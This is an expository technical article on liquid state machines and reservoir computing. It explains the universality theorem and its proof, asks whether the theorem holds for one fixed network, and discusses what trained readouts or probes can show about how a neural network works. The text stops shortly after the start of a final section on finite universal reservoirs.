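# Liquid state machine universality and what readouts can show about a neural network

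## What is a liquid state machine, and what does it have to do with probing?

A liquid state machine is a model of computation that combines a fixed dynamical system, usually a network of simulated neurons with random connections, and a simple function trained to turn the system's activity at each moment into an output. In *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States*, Maass, Natschläger and Markram (2002) proposed the model as an account of how small circuits in the cortex might process a continuous stream of input. They also proved a universality theorem, which states that under idealised conditions these machines can approximate a very wide class of functions from input streams to output streams.

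Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside artificial neural networks, use a similar setup. They freeze a network, record its internal activity, and train a small function called a probe to predict something of interest from the recording. The random network in a liquid state machine supports many successful readouts, even though nobody designed it for any of them, and explaining how it works is a separate and difficult job. Researchers may likewise have successful probes for a trained network without knowing how it works.

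### The liquid, its state and its readout

The name comes from Maass and colleagues' image of a body of liquid disturbed by wind, sound or a sequence of pebbles. While the liquid is moving, its ripples at any moment depend on what disturbed it recently and when, so a good enough analysis of the surface could recover that history. Left alone, the liquid always returns to the same state of rest, so this memory lasts only as long as the liquid takes to settle. Some liquids would serve better than others, because the ripples have to differ when the inputs differ in ways that matter, but must not be chaotic. Fernando and Sojakka later tested the idea with a real bucket of water, as Maass (2010) recounts in *Liquid State Machines*. Eight motors stirred the water, video images of the surface supplied the state, and the set-up could in principle classify spoken digits.

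Formally, let u(·) be the input signal over time. The input history at time t consists of all the values u(s) for s ≤ t. The reservoir, which Maass and colleagues call the liquid, turns this history into a list of numbers, the state:

x(t) = (Lu)(t)

Here L is a filter, an engineer's term for a map from a whole signal over time to another signal over time. The notation is (Lu)(t) and not L(u(t)) because the state may depend on the entire history and not only on the latest value. The readout f then turns the state into the output:

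y(t) = f(x(t))

The readout has no memory. It receives only the state at time t, so that state must contain whatever the readout needs from the past. Training changes only f. In TU Graz's *The Liquid State Machine Framework*, training consists of recording the circuit's states under many different inputs, pairing each state with the desired output, and fitting f by ordinary supervised learning.

Maass defines the state as only the part of the reservoir's internal state that is visible to the readout. In the 2002 simulations, it was a list with one number per neuron, a smoothed record of that neuron's recent spikes in which each spike's contribution decayed with a time constant of 30 milliseconds. Anyone who trains a readout must therefore first choose which variables count as the state.

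Herbert Jaeger independently developed a largely equivalent model, the echo state network, at about the same time. This family of models is usually called reservoir computing.

### Six tasks on one circuit

One experiment in the 2002 paper illustrates the division of labour. The reservoir had two columns of 135 integrate-and-fire neurons each. These model neurons add up their inputs and emit a spike when the total reaches a threshold. The connections were random, but nearby neurons were more likely to connect than distant ones. Maass and colleagues fed four spike trains into this circuit for two seconds and attached six readout modules, each trained separately on its own task.

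All six modules ran at once on the same states. Two had to output the summed firing rate of all four inputs, one over the last 30 milliseconds and the other over the last 200. A third had to detect a particular pattern of spikes across the inputs. A fourth had to respond when the rates of inputs 1 and 2 rose while those of inputs 3 and 4 fell. The other two counted coincident spikes over the last 75 milliseconds, one for inputs 1 and 3 and the other for inputs 1 and 2.

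Training used 150 examples. The experimenters then tested the circuit on an input that the training distribution could not have produced. Its underlying firing rates lay in gaps they had left between the training ranges, and its patterns came in an order that no training input had contained. The six outputs still followed their targets closely. The evidence is a set of curves for this one test input, with no error figure, so it shows that the circuit can do this but gives little indication of how reliably. The paper's text lists different wiring parameters for the two columns, while the caption to the curves lists the same parameters for both. In either case, nobody fitted the wiring to any of the six tasks.

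A readout that counts coincidences between inputs 1 and 3 therefore doesn't show that the circuit has a part dedicated to detecting them. Five other descriptions of the circuit would have equal support. But the circuit does contribute to the readout's success. Maass's 2010 review shows a later version with 270 neurons and seven strictly linear readouts, one of which had to output a product of other quantities. A linear readout can only take weighted sums, so the circuit itself must have supplied something equivalent to multiplication. This result doesn't explain how randomly connected neurons do that.

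### The probe as a readout for an observer

A probe has the same formal arrangement. In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) define a probe as a supervised model that finds the best mapping, within limits on its form, between a system's activations and a set of target features. The activations are recorded in response to a set of stimuli, and the features are defined independently of the system. If the stimuli are sentences, for example, the feature might be the part of speech of each word. Ivanova and colleagues trace the idea to neuroscience, where researchers were training such models on brain recordings in the early 2000s, before several groups brought it to artificial networks in 2016.

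One of those groups, Alain and Bengio (2016), gave the tool its name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), on the activity h of one layer of an image classifier. Here W and b are the probe's own weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model, and let no training signal flow back from a probe into the network. They meant a probe to test whether information about some factor is present in that part of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), dates the main period of such work on language to 2016–2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from one layer after another.

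The important difference between a probe and a liquid state machine's readout is that the readout is part of the machine and produces its behaviour. Maass likens the readout's weights to a computer's program. Without them, the machine does nothing in particular. A probe belongs to the observer, and deleting it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

You can't tell a network's own readout from a probe by the mathematics alone. Alain and Bengio's image classifiers end in a linear classifier trained together with all the other layers, and the probes on earlier layers have the same form.

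Maass and colleagues used readouts in both roles. In another of their experiments, a one-second spike train consisted of four segments, each a noisy copy of one of two templates. After the whole train had gone in, four readouts had to identify the template behind each segment. The researchers then replaced the circuit's dynamic synapses, whose strength varies with recent activity, with static ones. Accuracy dropped for every segment except the last, and they concluded that the state now contained much less information about earlier input. Readouts used this way, to measure what information a state contains, would now be called probes.

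### Information, use and mechanism

A researcher may use a probe to try to learn what information a state holds, whether the network uses that information, or how the network's computation works. These questions are easy to confuse because one successful readout can seem to be evidence about all three.

Readouts measure the first most directly. In *Distributed Fading Memory for Stimulus Properties in the Primary Visual Cortex*, Nikolić, Häusler and colleagues (2009), including Maass, applied simulated readouts to activity recorded from living brains. They recorded up to 124 neurons at once in the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised cats while flashing letters in front of them. Linear readouts could tell which of two letters a cat had been shown, almost perfectly in some sessions. They could also identify the first letter of a sequence from the activity that followed the second, so the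 activity still held information about a letter that had already been replaced. These results don't show whether the cat's brain used that information. Nikolić and colleagues wrote that they would like direct evidence that cortical neurons use it as their artificial readouts did, but that it was unclear how anyone could get such evidence.

Whatever a network's own readout extracts goes straight into behaviour, so the question of whether the network uses that information hardly arises, but it always arises with a probe. An appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network in which a probe perfectly recovers the sum of two inputs from a unit whose connection to the output has weight zero.

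Even proving that a network uses some information does not show how the network processes it. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of a researcher who removes part-of-speech information from an early layer of a language network. Performance drops, so the network was using the information, but it may process parts of speech several layers later. In philosophy, *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a similar distinction, treating information as one of four conditions to test before concluding that a model relies on a representation. The other three are exploitability, behaviour and role.

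Maass and colleagues did not intend the liquid state machine to supply a mechanism in this sense. They argued that, for their purposes, it was enough to ask whether different inputs lead to different states, without worrying about how a circuit encodes past inputs or where it stores them. They also contrasted a readout neuron with a human observer, who would look for distinct and stable features in the activity. The readout neuron doesn't need such features, because it can learn to give a steady output from states that never repeat. The activity it uses may therefore be of no help to someone trying to understand the circuit.

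"Readouts alone" can mean either probes on internal states or the network's final outputs, which anyone can observe without access to those states. A probing study uses internal activity that the outputs may not reveal, so an argument against relying on outputs does not necessarily apply to probes.

### The inference under test

Critics often complain that liquid state machines at best reproduce some of what the brain does without explaining how it works, and that there is no guaranteed way to find out which computations a working machine performs. Morrison's seminar abstract, *Heterogeneity and non-random connectivity in reservoir computing*, distinguishes two ways to interpret the output layer. As a model of real downstream computation, it is biologically questionable because all the learning happens there and is fully supervised. If it only demonstrates that the network represents some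 information, it remains unclear how a brain would pass that information on and use it. *On the Universality of Memcomputing Machines* (2017) raises a related engineering objection, that the mapping from input to output comes with very little control over the process. *Illuminating the Black Box of Reservoir Computing* (Metzner, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) still describes the transformations inside reservoirs as poorly understood and reports that the readout did most of the computing in some tasks.

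The complaint suggests a more general argument, which runs as follows.

1. A trained readout on a suitable reservoir can approximate any function in a very wide class, although nobody built the reservoir to compute that function.
2. The proof requires the reservoir to keep different input histories apart, and it contains no account of how the reservoir does so.
3. A probe is a trained readout on a frozen network.
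4. Therefore readouts alone cannot show how a network works.

The conclusion may well be true, but the argument has gaps. A proof that covers every suitable reservoir doesn't need to describe how any of them works. That doesn't imply that a researcher studying one particular network with well-chosen readouts would learn nothing about how it works. The first premise also leaves unclear whether a single reservoir serves all the functions or each function may have its own.

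The same theorem shows that any function in this very wide class can be obtained from the state by some readout. Readouts are therefore enough to produce these outputs, but the theorem doesn't show that they are enough to explain them. An observer with many readouts may still need other tools.

No published work appears to draw the inference, in either direction, though several come near it. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) likens a frozen language model with newly trained parts to a reservoir, but it is concerned with performing new tasks, not with interpretability. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) proves a "universal decoding theorem", according to which linear readouts of neural activity can support arbitrarily complex behaviour, but this result is about what a brain could do with its own readouts. In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*,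 from a 2026 book, Brette objects to drawing conclusions about the brain from the universality of neural network models. He points out that a disorganised pile of transistors could also compute anything if someone wired it appropriately. He is criticising an older kind of model, in which the modeller sets all the connections, but his point also applies to a reservoir whose readout the modeller fits.

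*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives the closest warning in the probing literature, though it is about the readout and does not cover reservoirs. According to the paper, if the probe is a universal approximator, a positive result may come from the probe's own power rather than from the representation under study.

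## What does the universality theorem prove, and how?

The argument above starts from a theorem in an appendix to Maass and colleagues' 2002 paper. Its one-sentence proof cites the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a standard result about approximating continuous functions, and a proof that Boyd and Chua (1985) had published for a related purpose in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*. Maass and Markram (2004) later gave full proofs in *On the Computational Power of Circuits of Spiking Neurons*. The reasoning is short, and going through it step by step shows how little it assumes about a reservoir.

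### The Stone–Weierstrass theorem

In 1885 Karl Weierstrass proved that polynomials can approximate any continuous function g on a closed interval as closely as desired. For any tolerance ε > 0, there is a polynomial p with |g(x) − p(x)| < ε at every x in the interval. In 1937 Marshall Stone generalised this from intervals to a much wider range of spaces, and from polynomials to other families of functions. The points of such a space don't have to be numbers, and in the proof below each point is the entire past of an input signal.

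Stone's version uses four terms:

- A space is compact if every infinite sequence of its points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. (This is the definition for spaces with a distance, which are all that matter here.) For sets of numbers, or of lists of numbers of a fixed length, it amounts to being closed and bounded.
- An algebra of functions is a set that contains the sum and the product of any two of its members, and every constant multiple of a member. The polynomials in x form an algebra. The linear functions do not, because x times x is not linear.
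- A set of functions separates points if, for any two different points x and y, some function g in the set has g(x) ≠ g(y). Different pairs may need different functions.
- A set of functions is dense if, for every continuous function and every ε > 0, some member of the set stays within ε of that function at every point.

The theorem is then as follows. Let X be a compact space, and let A be an algebra of continuous real-valued functions on X that contains the constants. If A separates points, A is dense. In symbols, for every continuous F: X → ℝ and every ε > 0 there is a g in A such that

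|F(x) − g(x)| < ε for all x in X.

A must separate points because if every g in A took the same value at x and y, none could come closer than 1/2 to a function that is 0 at x and 1 at y. Separation is also enough. For any two points, scaling and shifting a function that separates them gives a function in A that agrees with F at both. That function may be far from F elsewhere, but by continuity it is close to F near the two points. Because the space is compact, finitely many such neighbourhoods cover it, and taking maxima and minima of finitely many functions gives one function close to F everywhere. An algebra contains approximations to these maxima and minima because max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|)/2, and Weierstrass's polynomials approximate the absolute value.

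### The statement of Theorem 1

The theorem of Maass and colleagues has conditions on the inputs, the target, the reservoir and the readout.

Every input signal u must stay between −B and B for some fixed B, and must not change faster than some fixed rate B′, so that |u(t) − u(s)| ≤ B′·|t − s| for all times t and s. This limit on the rate of change is a Lipschitz condition. The signals have no beginning or end, and a machine may receive several at once.

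The target can be any filter F that is time-invariant and has fading memory. Time invariance means that delaying the input delays the output by the same amount and changes nothing else, so the filter can't depend on an absolute clock. Fading memory means that for every input u and every ε > 0 there exist δ > 0 and T > 0 such that

|(Fv)(0) − (Fu)(0)| < ε for every input v with |v(t) − u(t)| < δ for all t in [−T, 0].

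Determining the present output to a given precision therefore requires only the input over a finite stretch of the past, known to finite precision.

A peak detector, whose output is the highest value its input has ever reached, does not have fading memory. Boyd and Chua give it a single triangular pulse of height 1. Its output is 0 before the pulse and stays at 1 forever afterwards. A time-invariant filter with fading memory outputs some constant c before the pulse, and long after the pulse its output must return close to c, because the recent input is again zero. Its error is |c| before the pulse and nearly |1 − c| long after it. Since |c| and |1 − c| can't both be less than 1/2, no such filter can approximate a peak detector well, even for this one input.

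The reservoir consists of finitely many basis filters B₁, …, Bₘ from some class, and its state is the list of their outputs:

x(t) = ((B₁u)(t), …, (Bₘu)(t)).

Every filter in the class must be time-invariant and have fading memory, and the class must have the pointwise separation property. The property holds if, for any two inputs u and v with u(s) ≠ v(s) at some time s ≤ 0, the class contains a filter B with (Bu)(0) ≠ (Bv)(0). As with Stone's condition, B may depend on the pair. The class of all pure delays has the property, because a delay of length −s outputs u(s) at time 0. So does the class of leaky integrators, which sum the past input with exponentially decaying weights.

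Any finite set of delays will fail to distinguish some inputs, namely those that agree at the sampled moments but differ in between. The theorem allows this because it requires only that the class from which the reservoir's filters are drawn have the separation property. The finished reservoir may lack it.

Finally, the readout must come from a class with the approximation property. This means that for every positive integer m, every compact set X of lists of m real numbers, every continuous h: X → ℝ and every ρ > 0, the class contains an f with |h(x) − f(x)| ≤ ρ for all x in X. Linear functions lack this property. Polynomials have it, and in theory the populations of spiking readout neurons in the 2002 simulations do too.

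Under these conditions, Theorem 1 says that for every such target F and every ε > 0 there exist a number m, basis filters B₁, …, Bₘ and a permitted readout f such that

|(Fu)(t) − f(x(t))| ≤ ε for every allowed input u and every time t.

This is a bound on the worst error over all inputs and all times, which is much stronger than a bound on the average. But the reservoir is chosen after the target and the tolerance and may depend on both, so the theorem as stated does not show that one fixed reservoir can approximate every target. The theorem also does not refer to neurons or connections. A recurrent network qualifies as a reservoir if each component of its state is a filter of the right kind, but so does a set of separate delays.

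### The proof

Monzani and Prati (2024) present the modern form of the argument in *Universality conditions of unified classical and quantum reservoir computing*, and they follow Boyd and Chua closely.

The proof first reduces the problem to the target's output at time 0, F₀(u) = (Fu)(0). Because F is time-invariant, its output at any other time t equals F₀ applied to a shifted copy of the input, which obeys the same bounds as the original. Fading memory also makes the future of the input irrelevant, so F₀ maps a history, meaning a signal on (−∞, 0], to a single number. If the machine approximates F₀ for every history, it approximates F at every moment.

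Stone–Weierstrass requires the space of histories to be compact, and with the obvious measure of distance it isn't. Suppose that the distance between two histories is the largest gap between them at any time. Take a history with a single bump in it, and slide the bump back by one second, two seconds, three seconds and so on. Any two of these histories whose bumps don't overlap are a full bump's height apart, so no subsequence can converge. Earlier researchers had accepted approximations that held only over a finite interval of time. Boyd and Chua instead discounted the past. They chose a weight w that decreases towards 0, and defined the distance between two histories as

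d(u, v) = the largest value of |u(t) − v(t)|·w(−t) over all t ≤ 0.

The receding bump now matters less and less, and the sequence converges to the zero signal.

The space of histories is compact under this distance. On any finite window [−T, 0], the signals are bounded and limited in their rate of change, so by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem any sequence of them has a subsequence that converges across the window. Repeating this for longer and longer windows produces a subsequence that converges on all of them. This subsequence also converges in the full distance, because two histories never differ by more than 2B, so their differences before −T contribute at most 2B·w(T), which goes to zero as T grows. The limit on the rate of change is needed because the sequence sin t, sin 2t, sin 3t, … is bounded but has no convergent subsequence. Boyd and Chua drop this condition in discrete time, where signals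 can't oscillate between steps.

Discounting the past makes more pairs of histories count as close together, so fewer functions count as continuous. The peak detector, for example, is continuous under the ordinary distance but not under the discounted one. Fading memory keeps F₀ continuous. If d(u, v) is less than δ·w(T), then u and v differ by less than δ throughout [−T, 0], so, by the definition of fading memory, their outputs differ by less than ε. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2017), in *Universal discrete-time reservoir computers with stochastic inputs and linear readouts*, likewise treat fading memory as the way to secure compactness when time is unbounded.

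The basis filters come in next. Each one gives a function on histories, b(u) = (Bu)(0). These functions are continuous because the basis filters have fading memory, and they separate points because the class has the separation property. They need not form an algebra, but the polynomials in them do. An example of such a polynomial is 3 + 2b₁(u) − b₁(u)·b₂(u)². Stone–Weierstrass therefore gives a polynomial p in finitely many of these functions with

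|F₀(u) − p(b₁(u), …, bₘ(u))| < ε/2 for every history u.

Boyd and Chua stopped at this point because they wanted a polynomial. Their basis filters were linear, each one a weighted integral of the past input. To prove that such filters separate any two different histories u and v, they set the weights to u − v multiplied by positive factors that make the integral converge. The filter's outputs for u and v then differ by the integral of (u − v)² times those factors, which is greater than zero. They also remarked that their proof used only two properties of the filters, fading memory and separation, and Theorem 1 requires only these two properties of its filters.

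The machine's readout may not be a polynomial, so the last step is to replace p with a permitted readout f. The reservoir's reachable states form a compact set, because continuous functions map compact spaces to compact sets. By the approximation property, there is a permitted readout f within ε/2 of p on that set. The two errors add up to at most ε, and time invariance extends the result from time 0 to every other time.

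### The converse, and spiking inputs

Maass and colleagues add that the theorem holds in reverse. If the readouts are continuous, these machines can approximate only time-invariant filters with fading memory. Each machine has both properties because its basis filters have them and a continuous readout preserves them. Suppose a machine stays within ε/3 of some filter F. If two inputs are similar enough in the recent past, the machine's outputs for them differ by less than ε/3, so F's outputs differ by less than ε. If such a machine exists for every ε, F must have fading memory, and a similar argument shows that it is time-invariant.

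Together, the two directions show that the "very wide class of functions" in the last section is exactly the class of time-invariant filters with fading memory. Maass and colleagues suggest that this arguably includes every map from inputs to outputs that a behaving organism might need. However, it excludes a switch that stays on until something turns it off, and Maass points out in his 2010 review that liquid state machines therefore can't approximate arbitrary finite state machines. Feeding a readout's output back into the reservoir can overcome this limit, but the result is a different machine covered by a separate theorem.

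According to later work mentioned in *State-space fading memory* (Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues, 2026), reservoir systems can be universal without fading memory. This is compatible with the converse, which applies only to machines whose basis filters have fading memory.

Theorem 1 does not cover the spike trains that the simulated circuits received, because a spike train jumps between 0 and 1. The definition of fading memory also fails for them. Two spike trains that differ by less than 1 at every moment must be identical, so a spike that arrived a microsecond late would count as a large change. A second theorem handles spike trains by requiring a minimum gap between spikes, such as one millisecond, and by comparing the times of the last few spikes instead of the signals' values. With a suitable distance between spike trains, the space is again compact and the rest of the proof still works.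 Monzani and Prati describe one such distance, which replaces each spike with a smooth bump and adds up the discounted differences between the resulting curves.

### An example with two delays

Suppose that time moves in steps and that the input at each step is +1 or −1, as if from the toss of a fair coin. The target is the product of the current input and the previous one:

y(t) = u(t)·u(t − 1).

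The output is +1 when the last two inputs agree and −1 when they differ. This filter is time-invariant and has a memory of one step. The discrete-time version of Boyd and Chua's theorem applies to it. In that version, the reservoir is a row of delays and the readout is a polynomial.

A reservoir with two delay filters, one of zero steps and one of one step, has the state x(t) = (u(t), u(t − 1)). The polynomial p(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ then computes the target, u(t)·u(t − 1), exactly.

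A linear readout of the same state has the form a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c. Multiplying the target by x₁ gives x₁²·x₂, which equals x₂ because x₁² is always 1, and x₂ averages zero. So x₁ is uncorrelated with the target, and by the same argument so are x₂ and any weighted sum of the two. The mean squared error is 1 + a² + b² + c², which is smallest when all three coefficients are zero. The best linear readout therefore always outputs zero, even though the state fully determines the target.

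The scoring method also matters. If a threshold turns the weighted sum into a yes-or-no answer, the readout can be set to output +1 only when both inputs are +1. It is then right in three of the four equally likely cases, so a researcher measuring accuracy would report 75% against a chance level of 50%.

Without the one-step delay, the state is u(t) alone. Whatever u(t) is, the target is equally likely to be +1 or −1, because it depends on a coin toss that the state does not record. Every readout, however powerful, is therefore right half the time. The system lacks the separation property this task requires, since two histories that need different outputs lead to the same state, and no function of the state can tell them apart.

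A reservoir can also do the multiplication itself. Maass notes that if a preprocessor supplies all pairwise products of its inputs, a linear readout can compute whatever a quadratic readout could compute from those inputs. If the state includes u(t)·u(t − 1) as a third component, a linear readout only has to copy that component.

A fourth reservoir stores a single number, u(t) + 2u(t − 1), which is 3, 1, −1 or −3 depending on the combination of the two inputs. The readout (x² − 5)/4 turns these values into the required outputs, +1, −1, −1 and +1 respectively.

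| State | Best linear readout | Best readout of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| u(t) | no better than a constant | no better than a constant |
| u(t) and u(t − 1) | no better than a constant | exact |
| u(t) + 2u(t − 1) | no better than a constant | exact |
| u(t), u(t − 1) and their product | exact | exact |

The table compares mean squared errors. Three different reservoirs allow a perfect readout. One keeps the two inputs apart, one mixes them into a single number, and one multiplies them. A successful readout alone therefore does not show which of the three is present. The failure of linear readouts rules out the reservoir that contains the product, but leaves the other two.

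### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that a suitable number of filters exists but does not give the number. Boyd and Chua call it "a harder question" whether a reasonably small number will do. One of their examples is a device that smooths a signal, squares it, averages the result and takes the square root. They chose it partly because it is typical of filters that need very many terms in a standard scheme with linear filters and a polynomial readout. The device squares the signal near its input, whereas the scheme can apply nonlinear operations only at the end.

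The readout may also have to be very large. A general polynomial of degree three in 135 variables, one for each neuron in a single column of the 2002 simulations, has 428,536 coefficients, and the theorem does not guarantee that degree three is enough. For functions that are merely continuous, the error of the best polynomial can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the degree rises. Grigoryeva and Ortega use "universality" for the existence of an approximation and "capacity" for estimates of the error on a particular task.

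Even if a good readout exists, training may not find it. Boyd and Chua wrote that they knew of no general procedure for finding an approximation from measurements of inputs and outputs alone. Researchers often train linear readouts because the squared error then has no local minima where training can get stuck. But linear readouts lack the approximation property, so Theorem 1 does not apply to them. Grigoryeva and Ortega did prove universality for a family of discrete-time reservoirs with linear readouts. These reservoirs multiply the previous state by polynomials in the input, so they form the products that a linear readout can't.

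An actual circuit can be useful even if its outputs fall well short of matching their targets "as closely as desired". The experiment with 270 neurons and seven linear readouts, described in the last section, first appeared in Maass, Natschläger and Markram (2004), *Fading memory and kernel properties of generic cortical microcircuit models*. Over 200 test inputs, the average correlation between target and output was 0.92 for one of the recent firing rates, 0.87 for the simple nonlinear combination and 0.65 for a more complicated one. These figures are consistent with the theorem, which doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy with 270 neurons or with linear readouts.

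The theorem also doesn't account for noise. The separation property requires only that two outputs differ, so a difference in the thirtieth decimal place is enough, even though a real readout could not use it. When Maass and colleagues tested their circuits, they therefore measured how far apart the states were, and found that more separation was not always better. A densely connected column separated its inputs strongly but tended towards chaos, reacting as much to small differences as to large ones. Four sparsely connected columns classified noisy spike trains better because they responded less to jitter and more to real differences between patterns. All these circuits might satisfy the separation property, which would give no reason to prefer one to another.

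The proof also doesn't show how a given reservoir transforms its input. It uses only two properties of the basis filters, fading memory and separation.

The proof does not determine how computation is divided between the reservoir and the readout. Boyd and Chua showed that a linear reservoir is enough for any target in the class if the readout is a polynomial. Such a reservoir only stores weighted sums of past inputs, and the readout does all the multiplication. They then showed how to rebuild the same machine with a linear readout. The new reservoir's state contains all the products that the polynomial needed, and the reservoir updates them by multiplying its state by the input. The new reservoir is usually much larger, but the two machines give identical outputs for every input.

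A machine can likewise match a device's behaviour while working quite differently inside. Bainier and colleagues apply Boyd and Chua's theorem to memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. A memristor's internal state can change nonlinearly, but if the component has fading memory, a model with purely linear internal dynamics and a nonlinear readout can reproduce the component's voltage to any desired accuracy.

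## Does the theorem hold for one fixed network?

Interpretability researchers study existing networks, whose number of units and weights are fixed, so they can choose only the probe. Theorem 1, by contrast, allows a different reservoir for each target. Whether a similar result holds for one fixed network depends on its inputs, its size and the kind of readout.

### The order of the choices

In *Non-essentiality of Reservoir's Fading Memory for Universality of Reservoir Computing*, Sugiura, Ariizumi and colleagues restate Theorem 1 with its quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there exist", written out. Given a suitable class of basis filters, it has this form:

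*For every target F and every ε > 0, there exist a reservoir and a readout with error at most ε.*

A theorem about one fixed network would need the reservoir to come first:

*There exists a reservoir such that, for every target F and every ε > 0, there exists a readout with error at most ε.*

The second statement, strong universality, doesn't follow from the first. The class of all delays, with coin tosses of +1 or −1 as input, is a counterexample. Delays of zero and seven steps are enough for the target u(t)·u(t − 7), and a single delay of 100 steps is enough for u(t − 100). Each such target has a suitable finite reservoir, but no single finite set of delays works for all of them. The state doesn't contain the toss one step further back than the longest delay, so no readout can recover that toss better than a constant guess.

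In *Existence of reservoir with finite-dimensional output for universal reservoir computing* (2024), Sugiura, Ariizumi and colleagues argue that picking filters from an infinite class effectively means training the reservoir as well as the readout. This weakens the first premise of the argument about probes, that nobody built the reservoir to compute the function in question, because under Theorem 1 someone may have chosen its filters for that function.

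### Lupașcu's objection

Lupașcu disputes the theorem in his Sheffield doctoral thesis, *Novel Reservoir Computing architectures and learning algorithms*. He takes it to mean that any randomly generated recurrent network of n units can approximate any n-dimensional time-invariant system as closely as desired by training only the output layer. He had noticed that in many numerical experiments, training only the output layer could not make the error arbitrarily small.

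His proof treats the reservoir as a system of n differential equations and assumes it is controllable, meaning suitable inputs can steer it from one state to another. Two different inputs can then steer it from the same starting state to the same final state by different routes. The readout receives only the final state, so it must give both inputs the same output, even if it is a polynomial of high degree.

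A reservoir with one variable shows how this happens. Let x(t) = u(t) + ½x(t − 1), with inputs anywhere between −1 and 1, and start from x = 0. The inputs 0 and then 0.5 lead to the state 0.5, and so do the inputs 1 and then 0. If the target is the previous input, the readout should output 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. If the later inputs are the same, the two histories remain indistinguishable, because each new state depends only on the last state and the new input.

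In their 2024 paper, Sugiura and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't assume controllability. If the input can take every value along some line segment, no finite set of time-invariant filters with fading memory has the separation property. In their proof, a reservoir with m filters maps each input history to a list of m numbers. Fading memory makes this map continuous, and the separation property would make it one-to-one. But one can choose the input's values at m + 1 past moments independently and join them with straight lines, so the space of histories contains a copy of an (m + 1)-dimensional cube. A continuous one-to-one map can't fit such a cube into m dimensions, just as it can't fit a square into a line.

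The resulting confusion can leave a readout with a worst-case error no smaller than that of one that always outputs 0. Suppose that time moves in steps, that inputs lie between −1 and 1, and that only the last m + 1 inputs vary. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from the surface of an (m + 1)-dimensional cube to lists of m numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. Two histories, each the negative of the other, therefore lead to the same state, and at one of the m + 1 steps the input is +1 in one history and −1 in the other. Any readout of the input at that step has a worst-case error of at least 1, though it may still do well on typical inputs.

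Theorem 1 requires only that the class from which the filters come separate input histories, and it lets the number of filters grow as the target or the tolerance changes. Lupașcu therefore goes too far in concluding that the original proof of universality does not hold, and he proves a version of the positive result for sets of filters that do separate histories. He is right to object to the popular reading that a single random network becomes universal once its readout is trained. He proposes training the reservoir's weights or adding feedback as remedies. Under Theorem 1, enlarging the reservoir is another remedy.

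### Universality when the reservoir can grow

Echo state networks are universal in this looser sense. Such a network updates its state by the rule x(t) = σ(Ax(t − 1) + Cu(t) + ζ), where σ applies an S-shaped function to each component, and its readout is linear. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2018), in *Echo state networks are universal*, proved that for every discrete-time filter with fading memory and bounded inputs, some echo state network approximates the filter's output as closely as desired at all times. Their proof starts from the reservoirs they had proved universal in 2017. Feedforward networks can approximate any continuous function, so an echo state network can approximate the update rule of one of these reservoirs.

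The matrices A and C, the vector ζ, the number of units and the readout may all depend on the target. The theorem is therefore about the whole family of echo state networks, and it doesn't cover a network with a fixed, randomly drawn matrix A.

Cuchiero, Gonon and colleagues (2020) came closer to a fixed reservoir in *Discrete-time signatures and randomness in reservoir computing*, and call their result "strong universality". Their construction has two settings, a maximum power p and a lag l. The state contains every product of powers of the last l + 1 inputs, with no input raised to a power above p. At each step the reservoir keeps the products that don't involve the oldest input and multiplies them by every allowed power of the new one. With p = 1 and l = 1, the state consists of 1, u(t), u(t − 1) and u(t)·u(t − 1), which is the same as in the two-delay example with a product, plus a constant.

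The update rule doesn't depend on the target. A linear readout supplies the coefficients of a power series for the target, cut off at degree p and lag l. If the target has such a series for inputs up to size M, and its outputs never exceed L, the error is at most

w(l) + L·rᵖ⁺¹/(1 − r),

where r < 1 is the size of the largest input divided by M. The term w(l) shrinks as the lag grows, at a rate that depends on how fast the target forgets its past.

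The state has (p + 1)ˡ⁺¹ components, so this accuracy requires a large reservoir. If r = 1/2, the part of the error due to the power series is L/2ᵖ, and bringing it below 1% of L takes p = 7. With a lag of nine steps, the reservoir then has 8¹⁰ variables, or more than a billion. For any fixed p and l, the reservoir also can't approximate some targets at all, such as the input from l + 1 steps ago, which no longer affects the state. A single finite member of this family is therefore not universal, which agrees with the dimension argument. The same reservoir can be used for every target at a given size, but the size needed for a given error still depends on the target.

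Cuchiero and colleagues shrink the reservoir by projecting it at random onto fewer dimensions. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that some linear map preserves all squared distances among N points to within a fraction η, provided that the new space has at least 24·ln N/(3η² − 2η³) dimensions. For p = 3 and l = 9, N is 1,048,576, so about 11,900 dimensions are enough when η = 0.1. As the original reservoir grows, the projected system approaches a reservoir with random matrices whose entries follow a specified normal distribution. In this sense, a random reservoir can be used for many targets with only a linear readout to train.

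The guarantee on its accuracy is weak, however. The bounds on the extra error contain a factor of either ηN or √η·N³ᐟ⁴, multiplied by the size of the readout's weights. In this example both factors are above 10,000. Making either one small requires an η of about 1/N or less, and the formula then gives a dimension larger than N. So unless the readout's weights are tiny, the bounds don't guarantee a small error for a reservoir smaller than the original. The true error may be much lower than the bounds.

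### Finite reservoirs that are universal

The dimension argument assumes that the state depends continuously on the history and that the inputs vary continuously. If either assumption fails, one fixed, finite reservoir can be universal.

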